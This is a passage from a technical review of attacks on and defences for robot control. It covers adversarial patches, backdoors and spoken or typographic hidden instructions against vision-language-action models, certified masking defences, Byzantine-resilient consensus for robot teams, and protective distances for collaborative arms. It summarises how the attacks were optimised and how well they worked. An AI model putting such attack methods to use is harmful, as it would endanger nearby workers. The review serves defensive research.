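On FastWAM, patch B lowered the success rate by 63 percentage points, but a random pattern of the same size lowered it by 33. Without the random patch, a reader would have blamed the whole loss on the optimisation. In the Spatial suite, FastWAM completed 55% of runs with the random patch, 58% with patch A and 49% with patch B, so the optimised colours added little or nothing there. Any large, unfamiliar pattern seems to disturb FastWAM easily, which would be a problem in a factory even without an attacker.

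The result for LaWAM is better evidence of an adversarial effect. The random patch lowered its success rate by less than 7 points, while patch B lowered it by 62, even though the attackers did not use LaWAM to design patch B. In the Object suite, LaWAM completed every run with the random patch but only 16% with patch B. Keeping LaWAM's parameters secret would therefore have given it little protection.

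The patch's position also mattered. When Liu and colleagues moved patch B to three fixed places on the table, LaWAM's success rate rose from 37% to between 81% and 91%. In six tasks that required moving two objects, they placed patch B beneath the second object. Only 7 of 300 runs succeeded, and in 265 of the 293 failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. The group concludes that an attacker can choose which object to disrupt. That is plausible, but a robot having difficulties often completes the first half of a long task and fails in the second, and this test had no random patch for comparison.

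All of these figures come from a simulator. The group also printed both patches and reports that they disrupted a real robot, but the simulated percentages can't be taken as rates for real robots.

### Tests on real arms

Wang, Han and colleagues studied an attacker who can record only the start of a task (40 frames by default) and must then leave a fixed patch in place. Their method puts the patch where the model's attention is strongest, then optimises the pattern to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the gripper's path sharply. They printed an 18-centimetre patch and mounted it facing the camera above a real arm running OpenVLA, a widely studied VLA model. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 runs per condition.

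Yang and colleagues used a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres. They assumed no access to the models' gradients, so they estimated the gradients by running the robot in simulation with two slightly different patterns and comparing the results. Optimising the pattern took about a week on one graphics processor. On a real two-armed robot, the printed ball lowered the average success rate over five tasks from 43.2% to 17.6% for a model called RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0.

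Neither group reports a test with a plain or randomly patterned object of the same size, so some of the loss may come from having any conspicuous new object in view, as with FastWAM. That probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because π0 and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 17 and 9 points to random patches in Liu and colleagues' simulations, while the real arms lost between 26 and 60 points.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures but push the robot towards a movement the attacker has chosen. In simulation, OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch, 39.5% with an ordinary picture and 86% with a patch made without access to the model's internals. Making that patch took about 200,000 queries to the model. An attacker could run that many on their own copy of the model, but hardly with only brief access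 to the CELL's arm.

### Failed tasks and dangerous movements

Most of these studies report an "attack success rate", the share of runs in which the robot fails its task, including runs that would have failed without the attack. This rate is a poor measure of danger. The examples below show how such a test would score four possible outcomes in the CELL.

| What the arm does | Test result | Danger to the worker |
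|---|---|---|
| Freezes above the parts bin | Failure | Usually low |
| Drops a light plastic part | Failure | Low |
| Drives forward into the bench | Failure | High |
| Delivers the part after swinging past the worker's face | Success | High |

Two of the studies measure the robot's movement more directly. Han and colleagues count the share of steps in which the robot carries out the attacker's chosen action, such as staying still or moving forward. This distinguishes controlling the robot from only disrupting it. Yang and colleagues measure the gripper's average distance from its normal path, divided by the distance between the start and end of that path. Their ball produced averages of 0.19 to 0.27. If the start and end were 60 centimetres apart, the gripper would be off its path by an average of 11 to 16 centimetres, which is more than the width of a hand.

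Neither measure includes speed, force or whether a person was in the way. A test for the CELL should therefore include a patch optimised to move the gripper towards a dummy hand, and should record the closest approach and the speed at that moment. An attack designed only to make tasks fail may just freeze the arm, so a designer who tested only that attack could miss the dangerous case, in which the gripper moves towards a person.

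### Why harm can outlast the patch

Han and colleagues' test on a real arm shows how quickly a model can recover. The arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket and stopped when a printed patch appeared. It continued when the patch was removed and stopped again when the patch came back. The demonstration covered only one task and reported no success rates.

Removing a patch doesn't undo what the robot has already done. In the earlier illustration, a 10-millimetre error would shrink to less than 1 millimetre within 11 steps of the patch disappearing, but a part the gripper dropped in the meantime would still be on the floor, and an object it pushed away might be out of reach. The controller may also still be carrying out a chunk of actions computed from the last bad image. FastWAM outputs 32 actions at a time, so a controller that ran all of them at ten per second would follow the bad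 plan for another 3.2 seconds.

*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of brief exposure to an adversarial patch in simulation, using the LIBERO benchmark. The patch appeared 3 or 10 times during each run. The success rate of the model π0.5 fell from 54.4% to 46.8% with 3 appearances and to 26% with 10. For SmolVLA, a smaller model, it fell from 41.4% to 18.6% and 6.2%. Some of these failures may be delays, because LIBERO stops a run after a fixed number of steps.

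In the CELL, the arm should therefore discard the rest of its planned actions after a suspicious image disappears, then check what it is holding and where the other parts are before continuing. A tester can look for lasting effects by showing a patch briefly at different moments, such as just before the gripper closes or during the handover, and then recording the rest of the task.

### Hidden instructions and backdoors

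Attackers can also target the robot's instructions. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial instructions disrupted robots' behaviour, and an attack called SABER that makes only limited edits to the wording. If the CELL's arm takes spoken instructions, anyone with a loudspeaker can try to give it one, and an attacker may be able to alter a recording so that people hear one sentence while the speech recogniser outputs another.

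Printed words could also be used in an attack. Horiba and colleagues mention "typographic attacks" on CLIP, a model that links images with text, in which writing inside a picture changes the model's output. Many VLA models use image encoders trained in a similar way, so a label on a parts bin might affect them as well. Where the arm has only a few jobs, the simplest protection is to let the worker choose from a fixed list of instructions on a control panel. This stops false spoken instructions, but words in the scene could still cause the model to act incorrectly.

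A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a trigger appears, such as an everyday object or a particular phrase, so ordinary tests rarely reveal it. MuTRAP demonstrated such a backdoor in October 2026, and PROTEA is the corresponding defence. If a company downloads a public VLA model and trains it further for its own tasks, the extra training may not remove a backdoor.

### Defences by mechanism

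Simple image processing does very little to protect learned robot control from attack. Wang, Han and colleagues' attack made 81% of simulated runs fail, and the failure rate was still 79% when they compressed each image and 80% when they blurred it.

Four more serious defences work in different ways. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, not one of the Zhang groups that studied cars) retrains the image encoder on attacked images. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) compares where the arm appears in the image with where its joint sensors place it. Horiba and colleagues suppress a signal inside the network. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of the image in turn and accepts an action only if it passes a test with a mathematical guarantee.

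The table gives task success on real arms.

| Defence | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack with defence | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, reused from other tasks | 68% | 20.3% | 45.8% | 400 |
| Joint-sensor check | 95% | 25% | 80% | 20 |
| Suppressing an internal feature | – | – | – | Simulation only |
| CertVLA | 90% | 40% | 60% | 10 |

The robots, tasks and patches differed, so comparing rows doesn't show which defences work better. CertVLA's improvement was also only two runs in ten.

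#### Adversarial fine-tuning

Designers normally have to repeat this kind of retraining for every new task. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a robot could reuse the protection instead. They subtracted the image encoder's parameters for task $i$ before adversarial fine-tuning, $\theta_i$, from its parameters afterward, $\theta_i^R$. They then added such differences, $\Delta_i=\theta_i^R-\theta_i$, to the encoder of a policy trained for another task. This works only if the policies share an architecture and starting parameters.

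Combining the differences from two tasks caused a problem. The two pointed in almost unrelated directions, so their average $\bar\Delta$ had a length of only 7.8, compared with an average length of 10.6 for the originals. The researchers therefore stretched it back to the original length:

$$\Delta=\frac{r}{\|\bar\Delta\|}\,\bar\Delta$$

where $r$ is the average length of the originals. In simulation, with both of the robot's cameras under attack, stretching raised success on the Goal suite from 76.6% to 95.4%.

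On the real arm, reusing the protection worked nearly as well as fine-tuning for each task separately, which reached 48.5%. This is the best-supported of the physical results because it comes from 400 runs, 100 on each of four tasks. But the results don't include how well the protected policies worked on the real arm without an attack. In simulation, the protection usually reduced success without an attack only slightly, although π0's fell from 81% to 75.8% on the Long suite.

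The protection also depends heavily on the attack used in training. With OpenVLA on the Goal suite, task success was 59% against the kind of patch the encoder was trained to resist, but 2% against another kind that diverts the model's attention. Differences taken from another training method gave about 72% against both. Optimising a new patch for the protected policy also made the attack much stronger, reducing task success for OpenVLA-OFT on the Long suite from 79.4% to 46.6%.

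#### Checking against the joint sensors

Wang, Xu and Li noticed that patches which work across many tasks usually disturb how the model represents the robot itself. Some hide the arm, and others create what they call a "phantom robot" at the patch. But a printed patch can't change the joint sensors' readings, which, together with the arm's dimensions and the camera's position, show where the arm should appear in the image.

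The defence then gives each image token $k$ a weight $\pi_k$ for how much it resembles the robot rather than the background, with all the weights adding up to 1. The alarm score is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}$$

where $d_k$ is the token's distance from the region where the arm should be. If 90% of the weight lies on the real arm and 10% on a patch 100 pixels away, the score is $\sqrt{0.1\times100^2}$, or about 32 pixels. When the score is too high, the defence finds the tokens that contribute most to it and blocks them until the score is acceptable or a limit is reached.

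In tests on a real arm that had to put a toy duck into a bowl, the defence detected the attack in all 20 runs. The arm completed the task in 16 of them, compared with 5 of 20 without the defence. All 20 defended runs contained the patch, so they don't measure how often the defence raises a false alarm. In simulation, the defence changed task success without an attack by no more than 3 percentage points.

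The researchers also tested adaptive attacks, optimising a patch both to cause errors and to keep the alarm score low. The patch either remained detectable or became about as harmless as random noise. This is encouraging, but they tested only one type of attack on one suite of tasks. The defence also has a clear gap, which they acknowledge, because a patch might change how the model represents an object without affecting the robot's own image. In the CELL, a pattern that makes a glove look like a part would do this, and the joint sensors would not reveal it.

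#### Suppressing an internal feature

Horiba and colleagues looked for signs of the patch inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature rose when the patch appeared and fell when it disappeared. The defence subtracts part of that feature whenever a simple detector reports a patch.

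The largest improvement raised π0.5's success from 26% to 32.4%, with ten appearances of the patch. Better detection would not help much, because success was only 29.2% when the researchers gave the defence the exact times the patch was present. The method seems limited because removing one feature repairs only a small part of the damage. Subtracting the feature all the time lowered π0.5's success without an attack from 54.4% to 35.2%. The method is useful for studying how patches work, but it isn't yet a strong defence.

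### How a certificate works

The three defences above worked against the attacks their designers tried. CertVLA is a certified defence, so its guarantee covers every attack within a stated limit, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It works as follows:

1. The designer assumes that the patch fits inside a square of $P\times P$ pixels in each protected camera image. The patch may be anywhere and have any colours.
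2. The designer chooses a set of $K$ square masks, each $M$ pixels wide and spaced $s$ pixels apart, so that at least one of them completely covers any such patch. This requires $P\le M-s+1$.
3. For each decision, the program covers the image with one mask and computes an action.
4. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the $K$ masks in turn as a second one, and computes an action each time.
5. If all of these actions are close enough to the action from step 3, the arm carries out the action from step 3 and the decision is certified. Otherwise, the program returns to step 3 with another first mask.
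6. If no first mask passes, the arm carries out the best of the rejected actions, and the whole run loses its certificate.

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose three masks cover the left, centre and right of the image, and a patch lies under the left one. Without the patch, the gripper should move about 4 centimetres to the right. With the patch, it moves about 10 centimetres to the left, which the table shows as a negative number. Actions may differ by up to 1 centimetre.

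| First mask | Alone | With left mask | With centre mask | With right mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | Accept 4.0 |
| Centre | −9.0 | 4.2 | −9.0 | −8.5 | Reject |
| Right | −10.0 | 3.8 | −8.5 | −10.0 | Reject |

The program isn't given the patch's location, but every row includes one action computed with the left mask in place. That mask replaces all of the attacker's pixels with fixed values, so the action is the same as it would be without an attack. A row can pass only if its first action is close to this clean one. So whatever pattern the attacker prints, any certified action will be close to a clean one. The proof treats the model as a black box, so it also covers a model with a backdoor if the trigger is an object small enough to fit under a mask.

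#### What counts as close enough

Covering part of an image changes the action slightly even without an attack. Lu and colleagues measured these changes in ordinary runs for every pair of masks, then used a separate group of ordinary runs to set the overall tolerance. For their main results, they chose a tolerance that gives a new ordinary run at least a 50% chance of passing at every decision. A looser tolerance would let more runs pass but allow certified actions to differ more from clean ones.

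#### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only the similarity of actions, not task success. A robot given a clean image with two squares missing may still fail, so guaranteeing success also requires assuming that actions close to those predicted from such images always complete the task. In simulated patch attacks, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of its tasks, and all of those successful runs were certified. π0 completed 83.5% of its tasks, and 61.75% of its tasks were both completed and certified. On the real arm, 3 of the 6 successful runs were certified.

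These percentages could also be lower under other attacks, because the guarantee applies only to runs that pass the test, and a different patch could make more of them fail. In the CELL, the arm could stop whenever a decision isn't certified. This is safer than carrying out a rejected action, but it gives an attacker an easy way to halt production.

#### Patch size and cost

In one series of tests, Lu and colleagues fixed $P$ at 38 pixels. Masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart just meet the requirement, since $75-38+1=38$. That is about a sixth of the width of a 224-pixel-wide image, a common size for these models. Wang, Han and colleagues' simulated patches were 42 pixels wide, so this guarantee would not cover them at the same image size.

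The limit on patch size is in pixels, not centimetres, which matters for a camera on the robot's wrist. A patch that appears 38 pixels wide from 60 centimetres away appears about 76 pixels wide from 30 centimetres, so it can be within the limit when the arm starts to reach for a part and exceed it just before the gripper closes. Certifying larger patches requires larger or more closely spaced masks, and success fell in both cases.

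The amount of computation is a serious obstacle. Masks of the size above need five positions in each direction to cover a 224-pixel image, or 25 in total. One decision can require $25+25^2=650$ runs of the model on masked images. If each took 0.1 seconds and they ran one after another, the decision would take 65 seconds. Reusing results would roughly halve the number of runs, because the order of two masks makes no difference to the image. A powerful computer can also do many runs at once, and 26 are enough if the first mask passes. Wang, Xu and Li still consider the amount of computation substantial, and an attacker could increase it by making early masks fail.

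The masks can also hide nearby people. A 75-pixel mask covers 11% of a 224-pixel image, and the worker's hand may be underneath it. All the actions in that row then come from images without the hand, and they may agree on a path straight through the hand. That decision would be certified, so the cell still needs a separate way to detect the hand.

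## Keeping a robot team in agreement when members lie

Robots that work as a team often have to agree on a number before they can act together, such as a heading, a clock time or the position of a meeting point. Without a central computer, they usually do this by averaging. Each robot repeatedly replaces its own value with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours' values, where a neighbour is any robot within radio range:

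$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is robot $i$'s value in round $t$, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1. If the links connect the whole team, directly or through other robots, all the values converge to the same number. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) lists shared resources and relative locations among the things robots agree on this way.

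A liar can control the average by never changing its own value. Suppose three honest robots have an average of 10, and a fourth robot within range of all of them sends 100 in every round. If the weights are equal, the honest average $m$ becomes $(3m+100)/4$ after each round, so its distance from 100 shrinks by a quarter. After ten rounds, the honest average is about 95. The liar could pull the team toward any other value in the same way.

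### Discarding the extremes

The best-known defence is the Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, describe how it works when the designer expects at most $F$ liars. In each round, an honest robot does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the $F$ highest values above its own, or all the values above its own if there are fewer than $F$.
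3. It discards the $F$ lowest values below its own in the same way.
4. It averages its own value with the values that remain.

Suppose $F=1$ and a robot with the value 10 receives 9, 10.5, 11 and 100 from its neighbours. Averaging all five values gives 28.1. W-MSR discards 9 and 100 and averages the other three, which gives 10.5.

A false value can pass the filter only if it is no more extreme than some honest value. Suppose a false value above the robot's own remains after step 2. The robot must then have discarded $F$ values at least as high. At most $F$ of these $F+1$ values are false, so at least one honest robot sent a value that high. The honest robots' values therefore never leave the range they started in.

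The robots may still not reach the true average. In the example, the four honest values average 10.125, but W-MSR did not reach this value because it also discarded an honest 9. If honest robots start with headings between 0 and 40 degrees, a liar may still be able to steer the result within that range.

### The network condition

Discarding values can also stop honest robots from agreeing. Suppose no robot is lying, half of the team starts at 10 and the other half at 20, and each robot has only one neighbour in the other half. With $F=1$, every robot discards the one value that differs from its own, so the two halves never agree.

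An $(F+1, F+1)$-robust network prevents this. In such a network, for any two groups of robots with no members in common, either every member of one group has at least $F+1$ neighbours outside its own group, or the two groups together contain at least $F+1$ members that do. A robot with $F+1$ outside neighbours keeps at least one outside value after filtering, and at least one of any $F+1$ such robots is honest.

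Checking this condition directly means examining every pair of groups. There are 28,501 pairs in a team of ten robots and about 1.7 billion in a team of twenty. Lee and Panagou note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly for every large network. The links also change as the robots move, and a robot learns about distant links only from messages, which may be false.

### Guessing the number of liars

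The designer must choose $F$ in advance. If two neighbours in the example sent 100 instead of one, making the values 9, 10.5, 100 and 100, W-MSR with $F=1$ would give 40.2, hardly better than the plain average of 45.9.

Choosing a large $F$ to be safe has drawbacks. According to *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023), each robot needs at least $2F+1$ neighbours, and at least $F+1$ honest robots must observe a change themselves before the team's value changes to reflect it. With $F=2$, three honest robots in a search team would have to spot the missing person independently. W-MSR treats one robot's genuine discovery as an outlier. A car faces the same difficulty when only its partner can see a motorcycle behind a lorry.

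### Formations that keep enough links

Lee and Panagou replaced the network condition with one that a robot can check by counting. In a team of $n$ robots, W-MSR works if every honest robot always has at least

$$F+\lfloor n/2\rfloor$$

neighbours, where $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ is half the team, rounded down. Their controller changes each robot's intended velocity as little as possible while keeping this number of neighbours and avoiding collisions.

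If the JUNCTION's four participants used this rule to agree on a value despite one liar, each would need $1+2=3$ neighbours, so all four would have to be in range of one another. In a team of 20 with one liar, each robot would need 11 neighbours. The rule suits a tight convoy better than a search over a large area, although some networks with fewer links would also work.

### Trust from radio signals

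A robot can also judge a message by its radio signal instead of its content. *Crowd Vetting* (Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil, 2020) uses the directions from which Wi-Fi signals arrive to detect a robot that poses as several. If ten supposed robots all transmit from the same place, they are probably one. Each robot forms a first opinion of its neighbours from a few messages, then takes a majority vote among those it trusts. In some cases with ten fake identities for every honest robot, the number of rounds needed does not depend on the size of the team.

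Ballotta and colleagues turn such measurements into a running score. Let $\alpha_{ij}(s)$, between 0 and 1, measure how genuine robot $j$'s message at time $s$ appears to robot $i$. The score is

$$\beta_{ij}(t)=\sum_{s=0}^{t}\big(\alpha_{ij}(s)-\tfrac12\big)$$

and robot $i$ includes $j$ in its average only while the score is at least zero. This needs no guess of $F$ and no extra links beyond those that connect the honest robots.

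This approach takes time. Suppose a liar's messages average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A robot would wrongly trust the liar about 37% of the time after one message and about 2% after 36. At ten messages per second, 36 messages take 3.6 seconds, by which time two cars may already have passed through a junction. To limit the damage from early mistakes, each robot also gives some weight to its own starting value and gradually reduces that weight. Reducing it more slowly makes the final agreement more accurate but makes the team wait longer to act.

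The method assumes that the signals are right on average and that a sender can't manipulate them. More fundamentally, a signal's direction shows where a message came from but not whether it is true. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues acknowledge that a liar using only its own identity looks trustworthy and can cast false votes. An authenticated insider at the JUNCTION is such a liar, so radio fingerprints would add little to the protection certificates already give there.

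### Accusations and blocklists

In Wardega and colleagues' system, a robot that catches another in a lie signs an accusation, which the others pass on until every robot has it. Each robot then works out the same blocklist by pairing accusers with the robots they accuse, making as many pairs as possible without using any robot twice. It ignores the observations of every robot in a pair.

The team blocks the accuser as well as the accused because an accusation alone doesn't show which of them is lying. If honest robots never accuse each other, each blocked pair contains at least one liar, so two liars can get at most two honest robots blocked, however many accusations they make.

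In the paper's example, seven robots track a target, and robots 1 and 6 report false positions. Robot 3 sees the real target and accuses both. Robot 0 travels to the position robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses robot 1. The team pairs each accuser with a robot it accused, 3 with 6 and 0 with 1, and blocks all four. This removes both liars but also robot 3, which had seen the real target. Blocked honest robots still move with the team and forward messages.

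This method adapts to the actual number of liars, and one honest observer can be enough to spread new information. It worked in simulation with hundreds of robots. However, it assumes that the team's membership is fixed, that a central authority issues identities, and that no honest robot ever makes a false accusation. The last assumption would be hard to meet at the JUNCTION, where an honest car can misplace another by half a metre. The method also needs enough accusers. If only robot 3 accused anybody, the team could form just one pair, and one of the liars would remain.

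| Method | Must the designer set $F$? | Links needed | Main assumption | Cost to an honest team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-MSR | Yes | $(F+1,F+1)$-robust network | At most $F$ liars | Discards honest values and single discoveries |
| Minimum number of neighbours | Yes | $F$ plus half the team for each robot | Liars move normally | The same, and the team must stay close together |
| Radio trust | No | Enough to connect the honest robots | Senders cannot manipulate the signals | Slower or less accurate agreement |
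| Blocklist | No | Team stays connected without its liars | Honest robots never accuse each other | None until a robot makes an accusation |

The evidence for all three alternatives to plain W-MSR comes from simulations, so it doesn't show how they cope with real radio interference or faulty sensors. The blocklist looks the most practical for a closed warehouse fleet whose robots can reliably check each other's reports. W-MSR is easier to justify for a small, closely connected team that needs an answer immediately.

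### Misleading teammates through behaviour

Robots that learn to cooperate by trial and error often coordinate without sending messages, because each learns what its teammates' movements usually mean. A compromised robot can therefore mislead its teammates through its movements, without sending any false messages.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023; not the Li team behind ROBOSAC) gives examples from StarCraft II, a battle game in which a separate policy controls each unit. In one battle, a compromised unit moved away from the fight and drew two teammates after it, leaving a single unit to face three opponents. In another, the compromised unit advanced as if to help. Two damaged teammates fell back in response, and the enemy destroyed a weaker teammate they had left exposed.

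Researchers call such behaviour an adversarial policy. The attacker can find one with ordinary reinforcement learning by rewarding the compromised robot whenever the team does badly. If the teammates' policies are fixed, they are part of the environment that the attacker learns to exploit. W-MSR can't help because there are no messages to discard.

An attacker may not need to control a teammate. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) slightly altered what team members observed so that their views no longer matched. Two robots chasing the same target might then see it in different places and fail to intercept it. The attacks worked in tests on 22 simulated tasks without access to the team's policies.

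A robot that misleads its teammates also stops helping them, so it is difficult to tell how much of the damage comes from the deception. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a single teammate acting at random could greatly increase the failure rate. Tests should therefore include runs with a teammate acting at random and runs with a teammate missing, just as tests of adversarial patches need a random pattern and a grey square for comparison.

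### Treating honesty as unknown

A robot can prepare for traitors by assuming that any teammate might be one, but then it never gets the full benefit of cooperation. Li and colleagues instead treat each teammate's honesty as a hidden fact that the robot estimates from behaviour. This makes the task a Bayesian game, in which players don't know each other's type and update their beliefs as they play. Each robot looks for the policy that achieves

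$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ specifies which teammates are traitors, $H$ is what the robot has seen so far, and $p(\theta\mid H)$ is its current belief about $\theta$. $V_\theta(s)$ is the team's expected reward from state $s$ when the traitors follow the most harmful policy, $\hat\pi$.

Suppose a delivery robot starts by assigning a 1% probability to its partner being a traitor. An honest partner stops for no visible reason on 10% of trips, and a traitor on 80%. After one such stop the probability rises to 7%, after two in a row to 39%, and after three to 84%. In the earlier aisle example, trusting the partner's reports was worthwhile only if they were false less than 3.6% of the time. If a traitor would always lie about the aisle, the robot should creep forward after the first odd stop, because 7% is above that limit. A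 robot that assumed a traitor on every trip would always creep, earning 0.6 points per trip instead of 1.

Real robots don't know these probabilities, so Li and colleagues trained a network to estimate the belief. Averaged over several kinds of attack and fault, their method earned 5.81% more reward than earlier methods in a simple matrix game, 5.88% more in a food-gathering task and 25.45% more in StarCraft. When every teammate was honest, it did about as well as standard training. The tests had only one traitor at a time, and it stayed the same throughout an episode. The theoretical advantage over earlier methods is guaranteed only in the long run, once the belief has settled on the truth, and a traitor that behaves well until a critical moment gives its teammates little evidence to learn from.

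### Training with broken teamwork

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams to cope when cooperation fails. They split the team into two random groups at the start of each training episode and hid each group from the other. They sometimes also replaced one group's actions with the actions least connected to what the other group was doing.

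The table shows how often teams of eight units won against eight opponents. The "Wolfpack" attack forces one unit to act badly, then does the same to the teammates that respond to that unit.

| Training | No attack | Broken teamwork | Wolfpack attack | One unit missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.8% | 7.3% | 14.6% | 13.3% |
| Against Wolfpack | 96.5% | 13.5% | 85.5% | 25.4% |
| Against broken teamwork | 99.3% | 88.4% | 79.0% | 87.0% |

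The most striking figure, 88.4%, comes from the kind of attack the team had trained against, so the last two columns are a fairer test. In those columns, the new method nearly matched the specialised defence against Wolfpack and did far better than the others when a unit was missing. Training against Wolfpack, by contrast, hardly helped against broken teamwork. This agrees with the finding of the 82,620-experiment study that robustness rarely carries over between kinds of disturbance.

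The standard team won only 13.3% of its battles with one unit missing, so simply losing a member can account for much of the harm a traitor does. Training can't always make up for a missing member. When three marines fought three marines, even the new method won only 25% of battles with one marine missing, although it won 93.5% in another three-against-three battle with different units.

The new method also scored highest when there was no attack, so its robustness did not reduce its normal performance. But the broken-teamwork attack replaced actions with a probability of only 25% at each step, which is much milder than a teammate that is always hostile.

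### Choosing when teammates fail

Training against a constantly hostile teammate can make a team too cautious. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore added a program that learns which teammate to make fail and when. The program receives a fixed penalty for each failure, so it learns to trigger one only when the team would lose more than that penalty. In a simulated traffic junction, it concentrated the failures at intersections and where cars enter or leave. Lowering the penalty produces more failures in training and a more cautious team.

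With faults present, this training raised the team's reward by 11.1% and reduced collisions in the traffic junction. In StarCraft, the gain was 114.9% for teams of three but only 9.3% for teams of eight. Smaller teams probably gain more because they have fewer members to take over from a faulty one.

Mguni and colleagues also compared their method with the Bayesian one. The two did about equally well when the same robot was always faulty, but theirs did better when any robot could fail at any moment. This is to be expected, since the Bayesian method assumes that the traitor stays the same throughout an episode. The comparison covered malfunctions, not a traitor that plans its deception.

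### When robots collide or block one another

Lee and Panagou assume that lying robots move normally, because erratic movement would expose them. A lying robot that doesn't need to avoid detection could stop in a narrow aisle, ram a teammate or drive out of radio range, which would leave its neighbours with fewer links than they need. Even if the team still agrees on a meeting point, its members might be unable to reach it.

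As Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, point out, filtering messages can't undo the harm done by a physical action. They also show that good results don't prove a team safe. Let $v^*$ be the best result that any policy could guarantee against the worst possible traitor, $W$ the result that the team's own policy guarantees, and $m$ the result it actually achieved. Then

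$$v^*-W=(v^*-m)+(m-W)$$

The last term is the harm that the traitor could have done but didn't. Sun and Wang constructed two situations that produce identical records, yet in at least one of them the team remains far from the best guarantee, however long it operates. Their model assumes that the team sees only its planned actions and the outcomes, not what each robot actually did. In such a team, a thousand successful missions could mean that there is no traitor or that the traitor is waiting, so a tester has to put a hostile robot in the team.

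Collision avoidance also needs different assumptions. If two robots approach each other, each moving at 1 metre per second and able to brake at 1 metre per second squared, each needs half a metre to stop, so a gap of 1 metre is enough. If one keeps going, it covers a full metre while the other stops, so the gap must be 1.5 metres, and it can still hit the stationary robot afterwards. Lee and Panagou's guarantee against collisions holds only if every robot uses their controller. If a hostile robot doesn't, a larger gap gives the others time to move aside, but only a limit on its speed or force that its software can't override will reduce the force of a collision.

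Teammates could also physically restrain a misbehaving robot. Wardega and colleagues describe earlier work in which patrolling robots surrounded one and blocked its path. This can stop a robot that ignores messages, but it makes a false accusation more harmful, because teammates would trap an honest robot as well as silence it, and some of them would have to stay to hold it there.

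## Preventing injury when perception is wrong

An attack on the CELL could make the camera misplace a worker by half a metre. Whether the arm then injures them depends on how much distance it was keeping and whether anything other than the camera can slow or stop it.

### The protective distance

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops a robot when a person comes too near. The controller compares the distance between them with a protective distance, the shortest at which the robot can still stop in time. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots:

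$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

Suppose a person in the cell walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Person's travel until the arm has stopped, 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | Arm's travel before it starts to brake, 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
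| $S_s$ | Arm's braking distance | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the arm's measured position | 0.01 m |
| $S_p$ | Protective distance | 1.05 m |

Equipment that detects people and stops more slowly needs much more room. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* (2021), a test protocol from an EU project, gives the example of a lidar system that takes 0.4 seconds to detect a person and an arm that takes about half a second to stop. At the same two speeds, the protective distance is 2.5 metres.

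### What the uncertainty terms leave out

An error of 0.5 metres in the person's position is ten times the 0.05 metres that $Z_d$ allows. If the person appears 0.5 metres too far away, the arm starts to react when the person is actually 0.55 metres from it. The person and the arm together cover 0.89 metres before the arm stops, so they collide. With steady braking, the arm is still moving at about 0.6 metres per second when it hits the person.

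A delay can be worse than a false position. The gap between the arm and the person closes at 2.6 metres per second, so an undetected delay of 0.5 seconds adds 1.3 metres to the distance needed. That is more than the entire protective distance, so the arm would hit the person at full speed. Half a second is a modest assumption, since CP-FREEZER delayed a car's detections by over 3 seconds. Delays are easier to catch than false positions, though, because a separate timer can stop the arm whenever no fresh measurement arrives.

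The uncertainty term $Z_d$ covers the sensor's measurement tolerance. In *Monitoring RAS operation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (not the Wang groups cited earlier) estimated such a margin by calibrating a camera five times. They found a spread of 5 centimetres, so they enlarged the area around a detected person by 15 centimetres for 99.7% confidence. This is reasonable for random calibration errors, which rarely exceed three times their usual spread, but an attacker can produce a large error every time.

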